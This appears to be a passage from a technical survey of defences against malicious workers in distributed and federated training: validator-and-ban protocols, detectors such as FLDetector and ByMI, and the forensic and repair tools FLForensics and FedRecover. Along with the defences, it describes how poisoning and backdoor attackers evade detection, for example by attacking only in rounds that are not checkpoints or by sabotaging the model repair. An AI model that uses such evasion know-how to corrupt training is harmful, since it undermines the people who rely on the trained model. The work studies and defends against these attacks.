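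Finite total harm matters less and less as training goes on. To reach high accuracy, workers have to take small steps, and a false gradient then moves the model only a small distance. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to bring the typical length of the gradient down to ε is, apart from constant factors, at most

LΔ/ε² + LΔσ²/(nε⁴) + nfσ²/(mε²).

Here L measures how quickly the gradient can change, Δ is the gap between the initial loss and a lower bound on the loss, and σ² is the variance of an honest gradient. Only the last term depends on the attackers. Halving ε multiplies the last term by 4 and the middle term by 16, so the attackers' contribution is negligible at high enough accuracy.

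Centred clipping with client momentum never excludes a worker. It can also reach any accuracy when all honest workers draw on the same data, but as ε shrinks, its attack term, fσ²/(nε⁴), grows as fast as the term for honest noise. The table applies the formulas to 100 workers, nine of them malicious, with ten validators. It sets L, Δ and σ to 1 and ignores constant factors, so only the trend is meaningful.

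| Target ε | Rounds without attackers | Extra rounds, with bans | Extra rounds, without bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 9,000 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 0.9 million | 9 million |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 0.09 billion | 90 billion |

In this comparison, bans come too slowly to help much at low accuracy. At the highest accuracy in the table, attackers increase training time by less than 1% with bans, but make it ten times as long without them.

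The proof has stricter conditions than the protocol. It holds only if attackers make up at most a tenth of the workers who aren't validating, which means one attacker among 16 workers. It also covers a version in which workers average without clipping, because they don't know how many attackers are active in a given round. In that version, the alarm for distant results limits the harm instead. If the workers knew the number, they could clip accordingly and the attack term would be n times smaller, but Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

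### The experiments of 2022

The experiments used a fixed clipping radius and far more attackers than the proof allows. Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. The malicious workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps.

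With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. Two validators in a group of 16 use an eighth of the group's computing power. Centred clipping without bans and two kinds of median, all of which used a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, the protocol's final accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of plain averaging.

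Attacking only every tenth step kept the attackers in the group about ten times as long but did less peak damage, and one validator was enough. Starting the attack at step 10,000 made no significant difference.

In one of the attacks, workers computed their gradients with false labels. The true labels are public here, so an honest validator who recomputes a gradient gets a different result, which exposes the attack.

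The other test was the initial training of ALBERT-large, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Without attacks, the protocol's loss was at most 1.3% higher than with plain averaging. With seven attackers among 16 machines, some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining would have taken. With 31 attackers among 64 machines, four validators per step were enough for the protocol to ban every attacker within 100 to 150 steps. The ALBERT tests left out "A Little Is Enough", the hardest attack in the ResNet experiments, because attackers would have had difficulty carrying it out efficiently across separate machines.

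As with Gupta and Vaidya's random checks, recovery in all these tests depended on further training after the attack.

### Shared data and identical arithmetic

Like DRACO, the protocol doesn't suit private data, and its checks can't reveal poison in the shared dataset itself.

Rounding differences between machines, which can already spoil DRACO's majority votes, could split the whole group here. Suppose the volunteers own two kinds of graphics card whose results differ in the last digit. An honest validator with one kind checks an honest worker with the other, gets a different hash and makes an accusation. Everyone then recomputes the gradient. Owners of the first kind of card ban the worker, owners of the second ban the validator, and the group no longer agrees on who belongs to it. The ALBERT tests avoided this by using the same model of graphics card in all 16 machines. *Optimistic Verifiable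 Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a similar problem for an auditor who repeats someone else's training. There, a dispute procedure based on hashes always fails unless both the auditor and the trainer prevent such differences.

Later work has shown that large groups of processors can produce identical results, though with drawbacks. Arun and colleagues' software for reproducible arithmetic originally required each company to train on a single processor. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended it to a cluster of 48 processors and trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on one ordinary computer and get the same bits.

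This required more than fixing the order of additions. Some processors round a × b + c once and others round it twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while others keep them, so the software makes every machine replace them. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how a machine divides up its work.

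The cluster ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard optimised software, a much larger loss than the eighth of the computing power that two validators among 16 workers use.

*TAO*, which tolerates rounding differences, slowed an eight-billion-parameter language model by only 0.3%, though this was during inference rather than training. If workers tolerated such differences, they could no longer settle every accusation by comparing hashes, and a committee with an honest majority would have to decide the hardest cases.

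Committing to the work before the checks are chosen also works for a single untrusted trainer. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the trainer record a short fingerprint of the model at every step and replay randomly chosen steps. Training a two-billion-parameter model this way took at most 1.19 times as long. The fast version depends on the trainer being unable to crack a disguised program that runs alongside the training and signs the records.

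### Attackers who come back under new names

The basic protocol starts with a fixed list of workers, which can only get shorter. An open project also admits newcomers, some of whom may be banned attackers with new accounts. One attacker might even register enough accounts to form a majority, which is known as a Sybil attack.

Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring computing work for each identity. A newcomer must compute gradients in every round and publish their hashes, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. It becomes a full member only after randomly chosen validators approve its work T times. A single missing or false hash gets it banned. There can be at most half as many newcomers on trial as full members.

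Splitting one machine between several identities is then a poor strategy. Suppose T is 10 and an attacker splits its machine's time equally between two accounts, so that each has an honest gradient in half the rounds. Each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks by honest validators. On average, the attacker ends up with about 0.002 trusted accounts, compared with one if it devotes the machine to a single account. With 16 workers, seven of them malicious, and one validator per round, an account needs about 280 rounds on average to earn ten approvals from honest validators.

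The attackers' share of computing power, rather than their share of accounts, must therefore stay below half. The limit is actually slightly under half, because malicious validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support more accounts.

This scheme is a heuristic without a convergence proof, and it undermines the argument for bans because the number of harmful rounds is no longer finite if an attacker can always return after a period of honest work. The trial period can only space the attacks out. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making it long enough for the model to recover and make some progress between attacks. In their experiments, a tenth of the total training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery.

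### Open training at a larger scale

Some recent projects admit strangers without recomputing their work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with participants who could join and leave freely. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacentre on nearly twice as much text. Its scoring scheme comes from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

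A validator measures how much a participant's update lowers the model's loss on small samples of text. The validator gives a negative score if the update helps more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, which discourages participants from copying one another's updates. Only the highest-scoring updates enter the average, and they are rescaled first so that an unusually large one can't dominate.

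Scoring an update takes far less computation than repeating the work behind it, which for a typical participant is 30 training steps on eight high-end processors. Scoring also tolerates rounding differences. But a low score does not prove that anyone lied, and participants have to rely on the validator's judgement, whereas the 2022 protocol let them check an accusation themselves. An update that improves the model overall while planting a backdoor could still score well.

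Recomputation is also harder when no worker has the whole model. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that splits a language model among devices across the internet, so no volunteer ever holds all the parameters. A volunteer can't recompute another's gradient from the public data alone, because the calculation also depends on signals from the parts of the model that other volunteers hold.

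## FLDetector and ByMI: naming suspects by statistics

Under Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, a falsely accused worker can prove its innocence because every other worker can recompute its gradient. A hospital that keeps its patients' records private cannot be checked this way. The server can only judge whether the hospital's updates look like an honest client's, and it will sometimes be wrong.

FLDetector flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, since a single round isn't enough to identify who is malicious. ByMI flags clients that differ from the others and limits the expected share of honest clients among those flagged. Both require a trusted server that can read individual updates, so neither works with secure aggregation.

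### Predicting each client's next update

An honest client's gradient depends on its data and the current parameters, so if the data stay the same, the gradient should change only as much as the change in the parameters implies. *FLDetector* (2022) uses this to spot invented updates in four steps.

1. The server predicts each client's update as g + H·Δw. Here g is the client's previous update, Δw is the latest change in the parameters, and H estimates how quickly gradients change with the parameters. The server derives H from recent changes in the shared model and in the combined updates.
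2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update that the client sent. The average distance over ten rounds is the client's suspicion score.
3. It uses a method called the gap statistic to test whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they form only one, it accuses nobody.
4. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two clusters by score and accuses everyone in the cluster with the higher average.

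The server then removes the accused clients and restarts training.

Suppose the model has one parameter, which has just fallen from 5 to 4.5, and H is 2. The server predicts that every client's update will fall by 1. An honest client that sent 3 last time now sends 2, as predicted. An attacker with the same data reverses the sign of its updates, so it sent −3 last time and the server predicts −4. The attacker sends −2, which misses the prediction by 2.

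*FLDetector* proves that attackers of this kind have higher expected scores than honest clients. The proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, that the loss is smooth, that the server uses plain averaging with a small step size, and that attackers reverse their updates. The result doesn't limit the number of false accusations, because many honest clients can still score higher than many attackers.

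### Why poisoned data pass the test

Suppose another client has falsified its labels, so that the best parameter value for its data is 10, while the honest client's is 3.5. The falsifying client follows the training procedure exactly. Its gradient is −10 when the parameter is 5 and −11 when the parameter is 4.5. The server predicted −11, so the mismatch is zero, even though the client pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

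The example is exact for linear regression, where H depends on the inputs but not on the labels. For other models it is only approximate, but a client that runs the training program on a fixed dataset is still about as predictable as an honest one. *FLDetector* considers only attackers who depart from the training program, so its claims don't cover data poisoning.

### FLDetector in later tests

Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector with a fifth of the clients malicious. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged every malicious client and no honest ones. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing, it flagged no clients, malicious or honest. People's handwriting differs, so honest updates vary more and false ones are harder to detect. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found FLDetector inaccurate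 in many cases and gave the same explanation.

An attacker who knows how the server makes its predictions can keep its updates close to those predictions. Khan and colleagues built such an attack and tested it across combinations of dataset, training algorithm and number of attackers. Some attackers escaped detection in all but one combination. The server also removed many honest clients, because false updates that resemble honest ones are hard to separate from them.

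FLDetector also needs clients that take part regularly. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, the server picked 50 of about 342,000 users in each of 1,500 rounds. The average user would take part in 0.2 rounds, far too few for a score based on ten rounds.

### When most of the accused are honest

A test can have low error rates and still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose it catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest clients. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious, it flags 19 attackers and 49 honest clients, so 72% of the flagged clients are honest. The table shows how this share depends on the number of attackers.

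| Malicious clients out of 1,000 | Attackers named | Honest clients named | Honest share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

Experiments in which a fifth of the clients are malicious therefore make a detector look much more trustworthy than it would be when attackers are rare. To keep honest clients below 10% of those flagged when there are 20 attackers, the test could flag at most two of the 980 honest clients, or about 0.2%.

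When attackers are rare, expelling suspected clients may do more harm than the attack. In a test on text from the website Stack Overflow, Khan and colleagues found that Fang and colleagues' attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. However, that attack is designed to lower overall accuracy, so the result may not hold for backdoors.

### ByMI: two gradients from each client

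*ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) caps the false discovery rate, the expected share of honest clients among those the server accuses. This share counts as zero if the server accuses nobody. The method has four steps.

1. Each client splits its data at random into two equal halves and sends the gradient for each half.
2. The server computes a robust centre ĝ from the first-half gradients. It can use the geometric median, for example, or a filtering algorithm that removes the gradients with the most influence on the average.
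3. It gives client j the score Wⱼ = (gⱼ⁽¹⁾ − ĝ)ᵀ Ω (gⱼ⁽²⁾ − ĝ), where gⱼ⁽¹⁾ and gⱼ⁽²⁾ are the client's two gradients. The matrix Ω puts the parameters on a common scale.
4. It accuses every client whose score is at or above a threshold, which it derives from the scores themselves.

With a single parameter and no scaling, the score is the product of the two gradients' differences from the centre. An honest client's differences are due to chance, so they are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. Differences of 0.3 and −0.2, for example, give a score of −0.06. An attacker with false data deviates in the same direction both times. Differences of 2 and 2.2 give a score of 4.4.

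Without the split, the score would be a squared distance, which is never negative. The server would need to know how large the squared distances of honest clients usually are, which depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. The split avoids this problem because honest scores are symmetric around zero, so the server can estimate how many honest clients have very positive scores by counting the very negative scores. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting* (2020) uses the same symmetry to decide which of many variables affect an outcome.

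For a target rate α, the threshold is the smallest positive ℓ for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −ℓ) / (number of scores at or above ℓ) ≤ α.

Suppose α is 10% and there are 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious. At ℓ = 1, 60 scores are high enough for an accusation and 39 are at or below −1. The estimated honest share is (39 + 1)/60, or 67%, which is above α. At ℓ = 3, 21 scores are high enough and one is at or below −3. The estimate is (1 + 1)/21, or 9.5%, so the server can accuse those 21 clients.

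The 1 in the numerator makes the estimate cautious, but it also means that the server must accuse at least 1/α clients or none. With α = 10%, the minimum is ten, so the method is of no use to a consortium of four hospitals. If a large project has only three attackers, the server cannot accuse them without also accusing at least seven honest clients.

### What ByMI guarantees

If honest scores were exactly symmetric, the false discovery rate would be at most α for any distribution of the data. Qian and colleagues prove the rate is at most α plus an error term when three conditions hold.

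- All honest clients' examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Extreme gradients are rare. Technically, the gradients must have a finite moment of some order above two, which is slightly more than a finite variance.
- The robust centre is close to the true average of the honest gradients.

If there are enough attackers and their average gradients are far enough from the honest average gradient, the server catches all of them with high probability. The threshold doesn't depend on a guess at f.

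The third condition, that the centre's error be small compared with the random noise in one client's gradient, is stricter than it sounds. For the most accurate centres that Qian and colleagues discuss, the ratio of error to noise is roughly √(d/n) + √(f/n), where d is the number of parameters, and more data per client does not reduce it. Their tests on images used 200 parameters and at most 149 clients, so the ratio was above 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little in that setting, and the evidence that the method works there comes from the measurements.

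In those tests, a pretrained network reduced each picture to a short list of numbers, and the clients trained only a simple classifier on top. About a tenth of the clients were malicious, and α was 10%. The attackers either mixed noise into their inputs or used inner product manipulation. Each cell gives the percentage of accused clients who were honest, followed by the percentage of attackers caught, averaged over 500 runs.

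| Method | Noisy inputs, MNIST | Noisy inputs, CIFAR-10 | Inner product, MNIST | Inner product, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI with filtering | 7 / 98 | 6 / 82 | 6 / 100 | 5 / 100 |
| Standard outlier test | 88 / 100 | 54 / 85 | 89 / 96 | 80 / 8 |
| Krum's scores | 27 / 94 | 53 / 59 | 75 / 32 | 79 / 26 |

The outlier test also aimed for a rate of 10%, but it relied on a formula for how honest clients' distances behave with many parameters and plenty of data, and that formula was badly wrong here. The comparison is a little unfair to Krum, because the experimenters set it to flag 1.2 times as many clients as there were attackers, so at least a sixth of those it flagged had to be honest. But this accounts for only a small part of its errors under inner product manipulation, where most of the clients it flagged were honest.

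A false discovery rate of 10% describes the accused clients as a group, so the chance that a particular client is honest may be higher or lower. Clients just above the threshold are more likely to be honest than those far above it, which matters if the accusation leads to a ban or a lawsuit.

The guarantee of catching attackers also covers fewer attacks than the Byzantine fault model allows. Qian and colleagues treat an attacker as a client with different data and leave some other kinds of attack to future work. A Byzantine client doesn't have to compute the two gradients it sends from halves of a real dataset. It can choose them to avoid accusation, or to distort the count of negative scores so that other attackers escape.

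### Repeating the test

ByMI's limit applies to a single test. Suppose the server has expelled every attacker but keeps testing in every round. Any accusation is then false, and with α = 10% the guarantee allows accusations in up to a tenth of the tests. A test that produces any accusations produces at least ten, so 50 more tests could easily produce 50 false accusations.

Repeated testing can help if the server combines the results before it acts. Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023), in *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, have the server compare the change in each client's parameters with the median change among the other clients. A client fails the test if the average difference over several rounds exceeds a threshold. The server ignores any client that has failed more than half of its tests so far, but keeps testing it so that an honest client can return.

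If attackers fail a test 70% of the time and honest clients 30%, a single test is weak evidence. But if the results are independent, an honest client has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of failing most of 101 tests. Shalom and colleagues prove that the server will eventually ignore every attacker and no honest client. The proof assumes that most clients are honest, that their data come from the same distribution and that extreme values are very rare. It shows that a suitable threshold exists but not how to find it. The experiments had one attacker among 5 to 20 clients and measured the model's errors, not whether the server accused the right clients.

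### Honest clients with unusual data

All these proofs assume that honest clients' data come from the same distribution. ByMI's test detects that a client's data differ from the others', which implies malice only if honest clients never differ. A children's hospital in a group of general hospitals would fail the test for the same reason as an attacker, because both halves of its data would shift the model in the same unusual direction.

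More data makes the children's hospital more likely to fail the test. Suppose its average gradient is 0.2 away from the centre, and the gradients of individual records have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 records, the noise in each half is about 0.07, so the difference is nearly three times the noise. With 40,000 records, it is 28 times the noise. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the hospital's patients are unusual in every round. If it fails 60% of its tests, a majority vote over enough tests will almost certainly exclude it.

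FLDetector avoids part of this problem by comparing each client mainly with its own past, since an unusual client can still be predictable. For the same reason, it misses clients with poisoned data, which are also predictable.

Excluding the children's hospital harms the model for children, and the usual measures may not show it. Suppose children make up 5% of patients, and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 60% while accuracy for adults stays at 90%. Overall accuracy then falls only to 88.5%, and a test by the server on data from the remaining hospitals may show no loss. Of the 50 papers on defences that Khan and colleagues reviewed, about half used data with the same distribution for every client, and only 4% evaluated the model for individual clients.

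The robust rules in Malkani's tests only discounted the atypical Swiss hospital. A detector could permanently expel such a hospital and label it an attacker.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

The harm done by wrongly suspecting an honest machine depends on how the suspicion is acted on. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts ByMI to networks without a server, in which each machine exchanges models only with its neighbours. The machines first train for a while with an existing robust rule, so that their models are similar enough to compare. Each machine then tests its neighbours once and ignores those it suspects from then on. An honest machine ignored by one neighbour can still reach the rest of the network through others.

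Zhang, Qian and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every honest machine cuts off all its malicious neighbours and the honest machines remain connected. After that, ordinary training converges at the same rate as in a network without attackers, apart from constant factors. This removes the permanent error that rules like Krum leave. The proof requires honest machines to have data from the same distribution, attackers to have clearly different data, and the network to be large and well connected. When a machine has few malicious neighbours, the theorem limits its false accusations to 2(log n)³. This limit is of little use in small networks, because for 150 machines it is about 250.

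The ByMI experiments used 150 machines, a fifth of them malicious, and set a target of 20% for the share of accused machines that were honest. Across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and initial training rule, ByMI caught every attacker in 17 and 99.3% of them in the other. The honest share of the accused exceeded the target in five combinations and reached 40% in one. How much the model improved depended on the initial rule. Under inner product manipulation on MNIST, accuracy rose from 11% to 97% with one rule, but only from 97.2% to 97.3% with another.

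Other recent detectors lack comparable proofs and let the server judge clients by more than their updates. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often accuse honest clients, especially when some attackers want to ruin the model and others want to cause specific errors. In its method, SafeFL, the server generates a dataset to help it tell malicious clients from honest ones.

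*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server has at least two known honest clients. The server reduces each update to the two dimensions in which the updates vary most and looks for dense clusters. The distance between the known honest clients determines how close together the members of a cluster must be. A second model then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. If these points link an outlier to the cluster, the server keeps the outlier's update.

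This method directly addresses the exclusion of unusual clients. Because the server judges every round afresh, it is also suited to handling attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. But it relies on malicious updates usually differing more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other, which attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" aim to make false. The evidence for *EnCAgg* comes from experiments on two image datasets and one news recommendation dataset.

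A lighter method tracks changes in each client's training loss. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) flags clients whose reported loss jumps or stops falling too early. The server gives a flagged client less weight for several rounds instead of excluding it, so an honest client flagged by mistake loses some influence but remains in training.

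In a test on MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, this raised accuracy from 41% to 84%. Bhaskar and colleagues give no rate of false accusations, and the test is too small to establish one. The attacker was caught because it reported strange losses. The server cannot check reported losses, so a client that reports ordinary ones will pass whatever update it sends. SENTINEL instead tests the signals that workers pass between the layers of a model, which an attacker must alter to do any damage.

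## FLForensics and FedRecover: tracing attackers and repairing the model afterwards

All these detectors have to identify malicious clients during training, before anyone knows what an attacker wants the model to do. After deployment, a user may report a specific error, such as a green car labelled as a bird, which the server can use to try to trace the clients responsible.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* introduces FLForensics, which starts from a misclassified input and identifies the clients responsible, but leaves the model unchanged. FedRecover takes a list of identified clients and rebuilds the model without them. Both methods need an honest server that can read and store each client's updates.

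Such an investigation can still be necessary with robust aggregation rules. In one test of FLForensics, 20 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 68% of images that contained the attackers' trigger. With two robust rules, the trimmed mean and the median, it worked on 95% and 93%, respectively.

### Measuring each client's part in a mistake

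During training, the server saves the model and the clients' updates in some of the rounds, called checkpoints. Once someone has found a misclassified input x with the wrong label y, the server gives client i the influence score

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜⁱ.

The sum runs over the checkpoints in which the client took part. The model's parameters at checkpoint t are wₜ, the client's update gₜⁱ is the change it proposes to those parameters, and αₜ is the step size. The loss ℓ(x, y; wₜ) is low when the model is confident that the green car is a bird, and ∇ℓ is its gradient. A high score means the client's updates lowered the loss on the wrong answer.

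The formula uses a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear near the current parameters. If the gradient is −2 and a parameter rises by 0.1, the loss changes by about −0.2. Adding up these changes over all rounds approximates the total fall in the loss during training. To divide this fall among the clients, the method scores each client by how much the loss would have fallen if the server had applied that client's update alone. If the server uses plain averaging and saved every round, the average of these scores equals the approximate total fall. With median aggregation, the scores only roughly indicate which clients influenced the model.

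In the tests, the server also scaled every update to length 1 before computing the scores, so that only its direction mattered.

### Telling attackers from clients with many birds

An honest client with many bird photos will also have a high influence score, because its updates make the model more likely to label any image "bird", including one of a green car. The server therefore computes a comparison score, s′ᵢ, with the same formula and label but a different input, such as an image of random noise. The honest client's updates make "bird" more likely for the noise too, while the attacker's updates mainly affect green cars.

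Suppose the model has two parameters. Raising the first makes "bird" more likely for every image, and raising the second does so only for green cars. At the single checkpoint, the gradient of the loss is (−1, −2) for the green car and (−1, 0) for the noise, and the step size is 1.

| Client | Update | Influence score | Comparison score | Ratio s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
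| Bird photographer | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Street photographer | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | not needed |

The street photographer has correctly labelled green cars, so its update works against the mistake and its influence score is negative. The other two are suspects. The server divides the sum of their comparison scores by the sum of their influence scores, which gives (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5. It flags as malicious any suspect whose own ratio is at or below this threshold, here only the attacker.

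With more clients, the server first groups them by their two scores, which it rescales so that neither dominates. It uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. The server treats every group with a positive average influence score as suspect and compares the ratio for the whole group with the threshold. It individually judges clients that fit no group.

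### What the theorem assumes

The theorem ranks the clients' scores under four conditions.

- At every checkpoint, an attacker's update alone would leave the loss on the wrong answer no higher than an honest client's would. For a genuine image with label y, the order is reversed.
- The loss is exactly linear over the distance of one update, so the first-order approximation has no error.
- An honest client with much data labelled y lowers the loss on the wrong answer at least as much as an honest client with little.
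- All clients take part in every checkpoint, and the comparison input is a genuine image of a bird instead of noise.

Attackers then have influence scores at least as high as those of honest clients with few birds, and so do honest clients with many birds. The difference s′ − s is also no larger for an attacker than for any honest client. In the proof, linearity makes each term of a score equal to the fall in loss that the update would cause. The first and third conditions determine the ranking of these falls, and adding them up over the checkpoints preserves it.

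The theorem explains why the method can work, but it does not limit false accusations. The scores could be equal or very close, and it doesn't show that the clustering will separate them. The first condition also assumes much of what the server is meant to find out, and an attacker who behaves honestly in some rounds violates it.

### Accuracy on five datasets

The tests therefore matter more than the theorem. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except for the test on fruit images, which used 40 clients, eight of them malicious. In the trigger attack, malicious clients trained on extra images or texts that contained a trigger and had a false label. The "A Little Is Enough" attack used the same data but kept the malicious updates within the spread of honest clients' updates. The edge-case attack mislabelled unusual examples and needed no trigger.

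Each cell gives the percentage of clients that FLForensics classified correctly, the percentage of honest clients it labelled as attackers and the percentage of attackers it missed.

| Dataset | Trigger attack | "A Little Is Enough" | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 0 / 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| MNIST | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
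| Tweets | 98 / 2.5 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 97 / 3.8 / 0 |
| Fruit | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 3.1 / 12.5 |

FLDetector misclassified every client under the "A Little Is Enough" attack on the first three datasets. Without the comparison score, the server flagged ten of the 80 honest clients as malicious in the trigger attack on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the server saved a checkpoint every tenth round, for a total of 150. Fifty checkpoints worked just as well. With ten, FLForensics still found every attacker but also accused three honest clients. When clients' data differed more than in the main tests, it missed 15% of the attackers but accused no honest clients.

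Attackers can try to leave fewer traces. The next table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when they varied the trigger attack.

| Variation | Backdoor success | Honest clients accused | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack in half of the rounds, at random | 55% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Attack in a fifth of the rounds, at random | 20% | 1.3% | 35% |
| Attack in every tenth round | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |
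| Put the trigger in random places | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Use a trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 12.5% | 100% |

Attackers thus escape mainly by weakening their attack. But a backdoor that works one time in five may still be useful to them, and in that test seven of the 20 attackers escaped. An attacker who knew which rounds were checkpoints might do better by behaving honestly only in those rounds, so it would be safer for the server to choose them at random and keep them secret.

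FLForensics does not work for attacks that lower accuracy on inputs in general. Because no single error is specific to such an attack, the server learns no more from the misclassified input than from the comparison input.

### When the mistake has no culprit

FLForensics handles a model's ordinary mistakes badly. Its threshold is a weighted average of the suspect groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. If any group is suspect, the server will therefore accuse someone, even if nobody attacked.

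The paper suggests first checking whether an error was caused by the attack. If the ratio of every suspect group lies between 0.2 and 5, the server treats the error as ordinary and flags no one as an attacker. In a test with 50 errors of each kind, the check correctly classified 96% of those caused by the attack and 98% of the ordinary ones.

That may not be enough, because ordinary errors are common. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model mislabelled 1,630 of the 10,000 test images. If the check misjudged 2% of these errors, the server would run about 33 investigations, and every client accused would be honest. A server should therefore investigate only errors that look deliberate, such as several green cars with the same wrong label. Somebody might also craft an input to incriminate an honest client, a risk the paper leaves to future work.

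### Rebuilding the model from old updates

Once the server has identified the attackers, it can retrain from scratch with the remaining clients. If it accused all the attackers and nobody else, this is exact recovery, though late. Retraining can also help when the server has missed some attackers. After the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, although two attackers remained.

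Retraining makes every honest client repeat all its work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of that work by having the server estimate the updates the clients would send. The server can't simply reuse their old updates, because the clients computed them in response to a poisoned model. In the paper's tests, a model built from the old updates alone did little better than guessing.

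The server instead corrects each old update for the difference between the two models, much as FLDetector predicts a client's next update:

estimated update = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄).

Here ḡ is the update the client sent in the same round of the original training, w̄ is the original model in that round, and ŵ is the rebuilt model.

FLDetector uses the same H for all clients, where H is its estimate of how quickly gradients change with the parameters. Cao and colleagues found that a shared H could leave the rebuilt model with accuracy close to random guessing, so FedRecover estimates the effect of H separately for each client. FedRecover's full procedure has five steps.

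1. The server removes the accused clients and returns to the model from which training began.
2. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients compute their updates as usual. The server compares these with the old ones to learn how each client's updates respond to changes in the model.
3. In most later rounds, the server estimates all the updates and combines them with the original aggregation rule.
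4. In every tenth round, the clients compute real updates, which stop the errors from building up. The server also asks a client for a real update whenever its estimate contains an unusually large value.
5. The clients compute real updates again in the last five rounds.

Over 2,000 rounds, this schedule requires about 222 real updates from each client, 89% fewer than full retraining, before any extra requests in step 4. In a test on MNIST with the trimmed mean and 40 attackers among 100 clients, FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. The backdoor had worked every time before recovery. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, and both had an error rate of 7%.

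### How close the rebuilt model comes

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the rebuilt model ŵₜ and the retrained model wₜ after t rounds:

‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ qᵗ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM(1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q),  with q = √(1 − ημ).

M is the largest error in any estimated update, η is the step size and μ measures the curvature of the loss. In each round, training shrinks the existing gap to at most q times its size, and errors in the estimates add at most ηM. If both models start from the same parameters, the gap never exceeds 2M/μ.

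The recovery is approximate, and its error depends on how accurate the estimates are, not on how much honest clients differ. The proof assumes that the losses are strongly convex and smooth, that the server uses plain averaging with a small enough step size, and that it has identified every attacker. It also assumes that M is finite but does not establish how large it is. Neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions, so the support for using FedRecover on them comes from experiments.

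### Attackers who remain during the repair

An attacker that the server missed can attack again whenever the server asks it for a real update. Cao and colleagues tested this on MNIST and found that FedRecover did about as well as retraining, except under plain averaging when the server had missed 40% or more of the attackers. The comparison also changed little when the server wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients.

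These attackers were still trying to ruin the model in the usual way. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack on the repair itself. Some malicious clients avoid suspicion by behaving honestly during the original training, then send updates during the repair that pull the new model back towards the poisoned one.

In the MNIST test, the server had removed 20 attackers, but 16 of the remaining 80 clients attacked the repair. The table gives error rates in percent.

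| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover, repair attacked | UnlearnGuard, repair attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23 | 5 | 24 | 6 |
| Median | 41 | 11 | 39 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 15 | 23 | 6 |

The attack undid almost all of the repair. In a separate backdoor test, it also restored the backdoor under plain averaging, with a 98% success rate, but not under the median or the trimmed mean.

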